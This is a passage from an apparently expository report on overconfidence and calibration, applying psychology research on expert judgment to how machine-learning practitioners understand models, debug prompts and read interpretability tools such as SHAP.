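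About 64% of the empirical studies they found dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and only 5% with overplacement. Most studies of overestimation asked people how sure they were of each answer, which makes overestimation and overprecision impossible to tell apart. The example of the 20 claims has the same flaw. Asking the reviewer for the probability of each possible total, from 0 to 20, would separate the two, because someone can be far too sure of a total that is too low.

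Moore and Healy used this approach with 82 people, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, they gave a probability for each possible score.

| Quiz | Average score | Average score people thought they had | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 |

People overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones. They make the opposite error when comparing themselves with others, wrongly believing they are worse at hard tasks and better at easy ones. So an engineer who says "most of my team understands this model better than I do" may still be overestimating their own understanding, and a survey that asks practitioners to compare themselves with colleagues can't show whether they are doing so.

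### How much overconfidence is an artifact

People can produce the pattern in the table without any wish to flatter themselves. Moore and Healy point out that people have only a rough sense of how a quiz went, so it is reasonable for them to combine that sense with what they expected beforehand:

$$\text{estimate} = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)y$$

Here $m$ is the score they expected, $y$ is the score they feel they got, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the feeling is less reliable. If someone with an $\alpha$ of 0.2 expected 5 but really got 1, they will guess about 1.8, provided their feeling is accurate on average. If they got 9, they will guess about 8.2. Both guesses are closer to 5 than the real scores are, which is regression to the mean again. On this account, practice may not help much. In the experiment, participants learned their score after each of the 18 quizzes,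 but their errors did not shrink steadily.

Moore and Healy credit the basic point about noise to Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu, who made it in 1994. Noise also distorts the scoring of single claims. Suppose an engineer is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence on average, but the stated confidence varies at random between 70% and 90%. An auditor who checks only the claims made at 90% will conclude that the engineer is overconfident, and one who checks only those made at 70% will conclude that the engineer is underconfident.

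Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting objected in 1991 to the way experimenters choose questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned about "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A person who assumes that a food comes from the country famous for eating it may be right about most foods but will do badly on a quiz full of exceptions. Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed drawing questions at random from a class of questions that people know well. Moore and Healy accept that this reduces overconfidence, partly because a random draw includes some very easy questions.

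These objections mean that not every overconfident quiz score can safely be treated as evidence of a general human failing, but they weaken the evidence on overprecision much less. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have excluded only 2%. Peter Juslin and others later found that the size of the error depends on how the researcher asks the question, but Moore and Healy report that none of these variations made people's ranges too wide. Later experiments by Albert Mannes and Don Moore also found overprecision to be common and robust, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*.

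Random variation can't easily explain a large gap between average confidence and the overall hit rate either, like the reviewer's 95% against 75%, but the selection of hard items could. A safety review is such a selection, because a team usually settles a model's ordinary behavior long before the review and leaves only what is strange or disputed. An engineer who is 95% confident throughout might be right on 95% of a year's everyday claims but on only 75% of the ones that reach the reviewers. Gigerenzer could fairly say that this engineer has no general bias, but the release decision would still rest on a confidence figure that is 20 points too high.

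### Forecasters, doctors and political experts

Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated experts. The US National Weather Service began including the probability of rain in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965, so its forecasters have had a lot of practice. *Who's more accurate*, from The Behavioral Scientist, quotes a passage from the popular book *Risk Intelligence* reporting that when forecasters said there was a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time.

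Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, tested four Denver forecasters who averaged 26 years of forecasting experience and nearly six years of giving probabilities. Two of them chose temperature ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the day's high or low, and the true temperature fell inside those ranges about as often as they expected. The other two were given fixed widths of 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit and estimated how likely each range was to contain the temperature. Their probabilities were considerably too high. With only two people per method, some of the difference may come from the forecasters themselves, but the result suggests that experienced forecasters can be calibrated on one form of a question and not on another. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*,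 drew on wider American programs and concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

Doctors judging pneumonia did much worse. *Risk Intelligence* reports that when they put the chance at 90%, only about 15% of the patients had the disease. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of work from 1981) studied physicians as they treated possible cases at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia but weighed symptoms sensibly according to how well each predicted it, so their judgments had some resolution but poor calibration. A colleague could have used these judgments to decide whom to X-ray first, but not to work out how many of those patients were ill.

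Trick questions can't explain this result, because the patients were real people who came to the clinic. Caution might explain part of it. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a doctor may say 90% and mean "we had better check". A safety reviewer has similar reasons to exaggerate a danger, while an engineer with a launch date has reasons to play it down. The number each of them gives reflects both what they believe and what they want to happen next.

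Political experts had an even harder task. *Expert Political judgment* (Collins) describes how Philip Tetlock asked experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes of an event, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could compare the forecasts with what happened. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task more than the experts, since nobody can foresee political developments that far ahead.

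Claims of expertise don't help much in deciding whom to believe. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe the correlation between people's claims of expertise and their later performance as modest.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying the skill of experts such as fire commanders. They set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. An expert's intuition deserves trust, they concluded, when two conditions hold:

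1. The environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues about what is going on or what will happen next.
2. The expert has had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

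An engineer may correctly sense that a training run is about to fail without being able to say why. If the engineer's past warnings have usually been right, that is a reason to trust the next one, but not any explanation the engineer gives for it.

Experts can't tell from how sure they feel whether the conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but this did not weaken his conviction about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is, so evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" makes people too sure. Five charts from the same interpretability tool can easily be evidence of this sort, because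 they will tend to agree even if the tool is wrong.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

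Even good experts are usually skilled at only part of their job. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. In Klein's experience, though, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to give judgments outside their own area, perhaps because they work with standard methods, get clear feedback and suffer the consequences of error. This is a reason not to assume that machine-learning engineers will overreach, at least where their work has the same features.

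A person who knows that a task fails the two conditions and is unpredictable can still avoid overconfidence. Giving a probability near the base rate (how often such things happen in general) lets them be well calibrated without any special skill. The conditions identify where *high* confidence could be justified.

### Which model-building tasks meet the conditions

Kahneman and Klein did not discuss machine learning, so the following sorting is an inference from their conditions and not a finding.

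| Task | Reliable cues? | Quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a familiar training pipeline | Yes, new runs resemble old ones | Yes, a score within hours or days |
| Predicting answers to ordinary requests | Mostly | Yes, if someone runs the model |
| Naming the training data behind a behavior | Sometimes | Only if someone retrains without it |
| Naming the part of the network behind a behavior | Few that are well established | Only if someone disables the part |
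| Judging rare or novel behavior | No | No |

An engineer who has trained the same kind of model on similar data 50 times knows what a healthy run looks like, and can find out the same day whether a change worked. If that engineer is 90% sure that a lower learning rate will stop the loss from jumping around, a manager has good reason to take that prediction seriously.

The same engineer's opinion about *why* the change worked deserves less weight. If they also removed some corrupted files that day, they will probably credit whichever cause they already suspected, and the next successful run will seem to confirm it. Selective checking can also seem to confirm a suspicion. An engineer who suspects that requests in Portuguese cause rude replies, and therefore reads only the Portuguese transcripts, will find rude replies only in Portuguese even if they are just as common in other languages.

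Rare behavior gives almost no feedback. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who approves the model on the strength of that test sees the same clean result whether the approval was right or wrong, and could repeat the experience for years without learning anything about the danger. With novel behavior there are no earlier cases to learn cues from. (How well researchers forecast the results of new kinds of training is a separate empirical question, which several experiments have tested directly.)

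*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that giving people feedback on their answers improved their calibration, with nearly all of the improvement coming after the first round. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks. The benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A team could therefore probably train its engineers to give well-calibrated probabilities for next week's evaluation scores, but that skill may not carry over to predicting a failure nobody has seen.

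There is also a theoretical reason to doubt reviewers' confidence about rare failures. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show that people can always expect to be calibrated if they learn each event's outcome before judging the next. Without that feedback, people who regard the events as interchangeable can expect to be calibrated only if they also regard them as independent. Reviewers judging rare failures seldom learn the outcomes, and their claims often rest on the same few assumptions about how the model works.

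When cues are weak but similar cases are plentiful, a simple statistical rule may do better than an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, where such rules beat the experts in 63, roughly tied with them in 65 and lost in 8. A company with thousands of past fine-tuning runs could build such a rule to predict which new runs will go wrong. It could not build one for a behavior that no earlier model has shown, because a rule, like an expert, needs similar past cases.

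## What practitioners say about their own understanding

Researchers have asked thousands of practitioners how far anyone can explain machine-learning models, and have interviewed several dozen about how they track down faults. The researchers seldom tested whether the answers were correct, so the answers are good evidence of what practitioners believe about their understanding but much weaker evidence of whether they overestimate it.

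### Surveys of researchers and data scientists

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of these, 912 answered a question about whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to "know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". This meant the system had to explain its internal decision-making correctly and in a way people can understand. Only 20% gave this better than even odds. The median answer was "unlikely", meaning a 10% to 40% chance.

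This forecast is pessimistic, but it concerns what users will know, and respondents did not rate their own understanding. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still feel sure why their own classifier fails on blurry photographs. The forecasts also depend on wording. The same survey put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 2047, and an even chance of full automation of every occupation at 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Despite the researchers' doubts about AI systems, about 55% of the 671 who answered another question thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

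Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, came closer to asking people about their own understanding in a week-long survey in October 2018. About 13,400 people answered a question on whether they considered models to be "'black boxes' with outputs that are difficult or impossible to explain". Roughly 10% were confident that they could explain most or all models, and another 48% that they could explain many. About 35% called models black boxes, but most of that group thought experts could explain them. The belief that experts can explain large neural networks is close to what Shiffrin and colleagues call the illusion of explanatory completeness.

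The confident majority may have been right. Their favorite toolkit was scikit-learn, which is mainly for methods simpler than neural networks, and people can often explain a regression or a small decision tree. The way they explained their models is a better reason to doubt their confidence. The most popular approach was to plot a model's predictions against the actual results, which shows how accurate the model is but not why it gives a particular answer. People who had spent more of their projects interpreting models also gave much the same answers as people who had spent less. If their confidence came from practice, one would expect it to vary with the amount of practice.

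In a smaller and more recent survey, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 users of explanation methods about a recent project in which they had used one. Of these users, 24 were academics and only six came from industry. Twenty-six said the method had helped moderately or significantly, but 15 listed not knowing how to check an explanation's quality among the difficulties they had faced, so at least seven people said both. Eight said they had either skipped checking whether the explanation was faithful or assumed that it was.

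The most common check, which 15 people used, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This check can fail just when an explanation reveals something important. A correct explanation showing that the pneumonia model treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk would have contradicted what doctors know, and someone using this check could easily have blamed the explanation tool. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

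Other surveys show what practitioners find difficult. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), participants chose their top five difficulties in building models into software. Twenty chose the lack of explanations for outputs, while nine chose attacks designed to fool the model. Asked about models already in use, 19 chose silent failures, which shows they know their models give wrong answers without any error message.

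*Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) reports that people with several years of data-science experience were generally more confident that they could interpret the output of explanation tools. Less experienced people ranged from uncertain to skeptical about whether two popular feature attribution methods would help them find faults in a system they were building. The experienced group may simply be better at reading the output. But Fisher and Keil's graduates were also more confident, mistakenly, in the field they had studied, so the survey answers alone can't show whether the experienced group's confidence is justified.

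### What companies and official reports admit

As described earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the largest models, have publicly acknowledged that training produces behavior they did not design. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the problem, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite him when they warn that the opacity of models raises safety concerns and can slow progress.

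The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. It adds that the tools for studying a model's internal workings require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Computer scientists also can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviors.

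These admissions are probably sincere, and the evidence supports them. They are also easy to make, because a company can say it does not fully understand its models without saying which of its explanations are wrong or withdrawing any of them. Anthropic also has a reason to stress the problem, since it does a good deal of the research meant to solve it.

### How teams explain failures

Engineers spend more of their time on narrower questions, such as why a chatbot got a customer's refund wrong. In 2020 Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers used explanation tools mainly to debug and develop models, according to *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026). Many teams now never train a model. They send requests to a language model that another company built and steer it with a prompt, the written instructions that go with each request.

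In *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 developers of prompt-based software who worked at universities, large technology companies, startups and elsewhere. The interviewers asked how they had identified the cause of an incorrect output and whether they were confident in their answer. Eleven said they were not always confident in their understanding of how the model behaves, even though some had written dozens of prompts. One said, "I have never been confident". Six described fixing faults by trying more or less random changes until something worked.

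One developer wanted a model to explain computer code simply, so they asked for an explanation that a sixth grader could follow. The answers were too long. The developer then added that sixth graders don't really like reading, and "for some reason" the answers got shorter. The developer did not claim to know why the change worked, so this is not a case of someone overestimating their own understanding.

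Others did make claims about causes. One developer's team left examples out of its prompt because the model "over-indexes on the examples", meaning it copies them too closely, while other developers added examples to improve results. Both may be right about their own products, but Liang and colleagues recorded these beliefs in interviews without testing them. Another developer followed expert advice that sometimes made little difference, and explained, "I just take it they know better than me". This is a small example of what the community-of-knowledge account describes.

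A follow-up survey of 50 developers, completed in July 2025, gives a better idea of how often developers need to find causes (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*). Among those who rated the question, 88% often needed to know which part of a prompt might have caused a behavior. This figure is somewhat high because developers rated the question only if they often debugged by reading the prompt or wanted help doing so. About a quarter of developers often debugged by consulting the model's own explanation.

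The researchers also watched eight developers, all graduate students, change prompts for up to an hour each. One had built an agent to play a video game, and the agent went wrong because the surrounding code fed it information about hidden levels. Rewording the prompt would not have removed that cause. The same developer wanted to go back to the model used in an earlier run but could not remember which one. Developers can therefore misdiagnose a failure for ordinary reasons unrelated to the model's weights.

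Several participants wanted to know why someone had changed a prompt earlier, but only two could find out, one from memory and the other from a spreadsheet. Fisher and Keil's finding about forgotten detail applies directly here, because the developers once knew the reasons but most had written nothing down.

Teams whose evaluations show that a product is failing often can't find the cause. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who develop products on language models, including engineers, designers and marketing staff (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). The interviewees could collect evidence of a failure but could not tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, in the model, or in retrieval, the step that looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Much of their checking was informal reading of outputs, which practitioners call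 "vibe checks". Van der Maden and colleagues defend this as a necessary adaptation to models whose outputs vary. Reading outputs is a sensible way to learn what a model usually does, but it won't show which of the three possible causes is responsible unless someone changes them one at a time.

Teams may blame the prompt because it is easy to change. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners in Korea, most of whom preferred to fix problems by editing the prompt because it was quick and cheap. "If we could fix it with prompting, we did," said one. That is good engineering, but a successful fix doesn't establish the cause. Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes last year's interest rate because retrieval keeps finding an old document. Telling the model in the prompt to ignore documents more than six months old may stop the error. The team will then be tempted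 to record it as a prompt problem, and will be surprised when the same faulty retrieval step causes errors in another product.

For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues placed a researcher in a three-person team at an American university for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025. This made the study less dependent than interviews on what people remember and choose to tell. The researcher spent 70.8 hours observing the team as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. They identified four main practices: finding workarounds to collect model conversations from teaching experts, generating extra data when the experts ran short of time, writing evaluation criteria with them, and combining human and automated scoring. All four are about what a good answer looks like, and none is a method for finding out why the chatbot gave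 a bad one. The study covers only one small team, but it suggests that a team can work on evaluation for months and learn little about why its model behaves as it does.

### General admissions and specific claims

An engineer may say that nobody fully understands these systems, also say that a particular failure happened because of the prompt, and be right about both. The first statement is usually about the model's internal mechanism, which engineers don't need to know to find out which part of an input caused an output. They can test the claim about the prompt by changing the prompt and checking whether the model still fails.

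An engineer's admission that language models are mysterious gives colleagues very little help in deciding whether to trust the engineer's diagnosis of a model's behavior. An engineer can make this admission every time and still be far too sure of each diagnosis. The admission could even mislead colleagues if they take it as a sign that the engineer was equally careful about the diagnosis.

Diagnoses that blame the prompt are especially easy to get wrong, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses a certain harmless request 30% of the time. An engineer deletes a suspicious line from the prompt, tries the request once, and gets a proper answer. That would have happened 70% of the time without the edit. An engineer who tries up to three useless edits in this way, running each one once, has a

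$$1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$$

chance of finding one that seems to work. To do better, the engineer should repeat the request after a single edit. If the edit did nothing, nine proper answers in a row would occur with a probability of only $0.7^9$, or about 4%.

Even if the model answers properly nine times without the suspicious line, the cause is still uncertain. Developers interviewed by Liang and colleagues reported that spacing, capital letters and other small details could change a model's output, so deleting almost any line might have ended the refusals. The engineer should also restore the suspicious line, delete an unrelated one of similar length, and rerun the request. If the refusals stop again, the content of the suspicious line probably didn't cause them.

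Many of the practitioners in these studies were cautious about specific causes as well as about models in general, but cautious people can still misjudge how much they understand. The developer who had "never been confident" about predicting a model might be right nine times out of ten on ordinary requests, and Moore and Healy found that people tend to underestimate themselves on easy tasks. We can't tell from the interviews whether that developer was too modest, because nobody counted how many of the predictions came true.

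## How interpretability tools change what practitioners know and believe

Interviews can show how sure practitioners are of an explanation, but not whether it is right. To measure both, researchers in several experiments gave data scientists a model, an interpretability tool (software that describes what influenced a model's output or what its internal activity represents) and questions with known answers. The tools helped less than their designers hoped, and in the largest controlled experiment practitioners did better without them.

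### Two ways to show what a model uses

Most of this research concerns two kinds of tool. One is an additive model that people can read directly, like the one for pneumonia. Its graphs show exactly how the model works, although people can still misread them.

The other kind explains a model that nobody can read. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides the credit for a prediction among the features. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game. With two features, the credit for the first is

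$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

Here $v$ is the model's average prediction when the features in the brackets keep their actual values and the software fills in the rest from a background group of people. The formula averages the amount feature 1 adds to the prediction when it comes first and when it comes second.

Suppose a model predicts a person's chance of earning a high income from two facts:

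| | Short hours | Long hours |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | 10% | 20% |
| Degree | 30% | 80% |

We want to explain the 80% for someone with a degree and long hours. If the background group has equal numbers of people in all four cells, the average prediction is 35%. Knowing only about the degree raises it to 55%, and knowing only about the hours raises it to 50%. So

$$\phi_{\text{degree}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(55-35) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-50) = 25$$

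$$\phi_{\text{hours}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(50-35) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-55) = 20$$

The credits add up to 45 points, the gap between this person's 80% and the average of 35%. Shapley values always add up in this way.

Without the degree, the model would give the same person 20%, but a practitioner who sees a bar of 25 points for the degree could easily misread it to mean 55%. The bar is smaller than the drop because a degree and long hours strengthen each other, and the formula splits their joint effect between them.

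The credits also depend on the background group. If 90% of that group had degrees, with hours still evenly split, the average prediction would be 51%. The degree would then get only 5 points and the hours 24, so hours would replace the degree as the more important feature even though the model and the person had not changed. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in the missing features. Each version can correctly answer a slightly different question, so a practitioner needs to know which question the software is answering.

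### Faults that practitioners missed

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use an interpretability tool, which was an additive model for six of them and SHAP for the other five. Each received a notebook with US census data from 1994 and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built in six problems that data scientists had described in earlier interviews. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. As a result, the model gave people aged 38 a much higher chance of having a high income.

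| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in as 38 | 4 |
| Two features with the same information about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands for weekly working hours | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

Participants noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. The two problems that most people noticed required little help from the plots. Participants caught the four faults in the data itself in 11 of 44 possible cases, or a quarter. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

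One participant said about the jump at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The tool correctly showed that the model favored 38-year-olds, but the participant took this as a sign that the pattern was sensible. Another ran a separate statistical test on the data, found the same pattern, and gave the highest possible confidence rating. The test was bound to match the plot because the model had learned the fault from that data.

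Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", which fits the community-of-knowledge account. Two of the 11 instead made little use of their tool. One of them realized that the plots were easy to misinterpret and wanted to check every earlier answer.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, who saw finished plots instead of working in a notebook. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on plots of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two types of plot. About half showed no understanding of the axes, and they often thought the scores were the model's predictions. This is a strict test, because someone can see which bar is longest without being able to define its units. But a person who mistakes a score of 25 points for a prediction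 of 25% will draw wrong conclusions from the plot.

For about half of the participants, the researchers scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, which shows that they paid some attention to what the plots showed. But the researchers found no difference in how reasonable participants thought the explanations were or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Overall, about two thirds of the 197 participants rated its readiness above the midpoint of the scale.

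People read the additive model's plots more accurately than SHAP's and with less effort. They were also more confident that they understood the additive model's plots, so in this comparison greater confidence went with greater accuracy.

### Practitioners with and without tools

The 2020 study had no group without a tool, so it couldn't show whether the tools made people better or worse at understanding the model. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) included such a group in an experiment with 119 practitioners, who had an average of 40 months' experience in machine learning. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data.

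The experiment used the census data again and divided the participants into five groups. Two groups saw ordinary plots, one from an additive model and one from SHAP. Two more had interactive dashboards, one from Microsoft and one from Google, that let them edit a person's details and compare cases. The last group had a notebook with no interpretability tool. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, such as which feature to remove or which change would reverse a prediction.

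| Setup | People | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| Additive model, plots only | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 |
| SHAP, plots only | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 |
| Microsoft's dashboard (additive model) | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 |
| Google's dashboard (SHAP) | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 |

Kaur and colleagues summarize this as five times less time and 17% less accuracy. The accuracy figure is a difference of 17 percentage points, which means the tool users got over a quarter fewer answers right. They also scored barely above the 40% expected from random guessing, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct.

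People scored no better with the dashboards than with the plots, although the researchers had hoped the dashboards would make them think harder. They also found the dashboards more tiring and needed more hints. One participant called Google's dashboard "extremely burdensome to navigate".

The difference in time is less certain than the difference in accuracy. Times in the group without a tool varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes, so a few very slow people may have raised the average a lot. That group also spent some of its time writing code.

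The group without a tool also had access to explanations. Its notebook included code for finding the most important features and a link to software for explaining single predictions. For at least one question, the optional hint contained a plot that the other groups saw automatically. So the experiment compares people who were given explanations with people who had to look for them. Hints alone probably don't account for the better scores, because the dashboard users took slightly more hints and had the lowest scores.

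### Answers that are good enough

Kaur and colleagues attribute the low scores to satisficing, which means settling for the first option that meets one's own standard. In Herbert Simon's theory, people do this because they have limited time, information and mental effort. Someone ordering food through an app, for example, might pick the highest-rated dish without reading the whole menu. Relying on a quick rule like this usually works well, but it fails if the rule is wrong.

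The paper's example uses data on the passengers of the *Titanic*. A model predicts that a 37-year-old who paid $52.55 for a ticket survived, and a practitioner has to say which change would reverse the prediction:

- increasing the size of the passenger's family from three to five
- lowering the fare to $10
- raising the passenger's age to 70

Either of the first two changes would reverse the prediction. Raising the age would not, because this passenger was traveling first class, and that advantage outweighs the effect of a higher age. The age plot shows that older passengers were less likely to survive, so a practitioner who glances at it has a believable but wrong answer within seconds and no obvious reason to keep looking. Changing the age to 70 and running the model again would expose the mistake.

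The evidence for satisficing is mixed. People who saw ordinary plots reported less effort and used fewer hints, as the theory predicts. The researchers also expected them to favor plausible answers over strictly accurate ones, but the four tool groups together gave plausible answers about as often as random guessing would. Three of the five options for each question were plausible in the researchers' sense, and 280 of the 470 answers (60%) were plausible.

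When tool users chose a plausible but wrong answer, it was mostly the one that stood out on the chart. This suggests satisficing, since participants who were guessing would have no reason to prefer that answer. Still, some participants may have hurried. Everyone received the same $25 gift card, whether they spent four minutes on the questions or 20, and regardless of how many they got right.

### Whether confidence goes with accuracy

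People who scored higher tended to be less confident in their answers in the 2024 experiment (correlation −0.25) but more confident in the 2020 survey (correlation 0.49).

Participants in the 2020 study rated how well they understood the plots and answered questions about reading them, such as which feature was third most important. Most questions in the 2024 study asked about the model's behavior, such as why it had made a particular mistake. Practitioners may be better at judging whether they can read a chart than whether they understand the model behind it, which they may judge poorly.

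The negative correlation between confidence and accuracy could also come from differences between the five groups. The practitioners without a tool were both more accurate and less confident, so combining them with everyone else would produce a negative correlation even if confidence and accuracy were unrelated within each group. A manager therefore can't infer from this result that the least confident engineer in a team is right.

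Confidence may also be a better sign of accuracy with some tools than with others. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked users to work out an AI agent's goal using different types of explanation. More confident users were more often right with one type but more often wrong with another.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured the confidence and accuracy of 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, across 3,735 reviews of cases such as credit applications and financial transactions. The reviewers saw a model's score, either alone or with one of eight Shapley explanations. No explanation reliably improved their decisions, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Three explanations clearly raised the reviewers' confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by about 1.5. The reviewers were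 using models rather than building them, but the pattern resembles the one among Chromik and colleagues' lay users, who felt they understood a model better after seeing attributions.

### Whether experience protects people

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists as they explored the *Titanic* data with SHAP. Each participant then answered ten multiple-choice questions. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%, though their average confidence was almost the same, at 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7.

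Naqvi and colleagues explain the difference in scores by the way the two groups worked: novices studied every plot, and experts skimmed. But there may be nothing to explain. The standard deviations were 16.4 and 17.3 points, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{16.4^2}{11} + \frac{17.3^2}{12}} \approx 7.0$$

The difference is 6.7 points, or two thirds of a question, which is less than one standard error. The data are compatible with anything from experts being about 8 points better to novices being about 21 points better. A study would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 6.7 points. The small difference in confidence could also be due to chance.

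The "experts" were also young. All 23 participants were between 21 and 30, and the researchers classified them mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge. The study therefore can't show how someone with 20 years of experience would do.

The observations of how people worked are more informative than the scores. Novices tended to treat SHAP's output as the truth about the model, while experts started from their own ideas about the data and often wrote code to check them. Some experts admitted that they didn't know how SHAP arrived at its numbers, and one of them said, "I can't confidently take decisions here."

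But skepticism sometimes misled the experts. Several saw strange patterns in the plots and blamed SHAP when the data or the model was the cause. Only two recognized that the tool was helping them find a fault.

The study's first round of recruitment gives little evidence about whether real practitioners are overconfident. The researchers asked recruits to rate their own AI literacy, but dropped the scale because almost everyone rated themselves highly. They learned from interviews that most of these recruits knew less than their scores on the knowledge test implied and were using generative AI during the study, so they discarded the whole round. In the final sample, self-ratings differed somewhat between the groups, with experts rating their machine-learning knowledge at 5.4 out of 7 on average and novices at 4.5.

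The larger studies suggest that experience helps only in some ways. In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment, experience didn't make people less likely to settle for a good-enough answer, although those who had spent more time with interpretability tools chose the visually obvious wrong answer slightly less often.

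### What practitioners do when tools disagree

Practitioners can try to avoid depending on one tool by using several, but the tools' explanations may conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several tools, and 21 had often found that the tools gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One participant had seen a past bankruptcy count toward denying a loan in one explanation and toward approving it in another.

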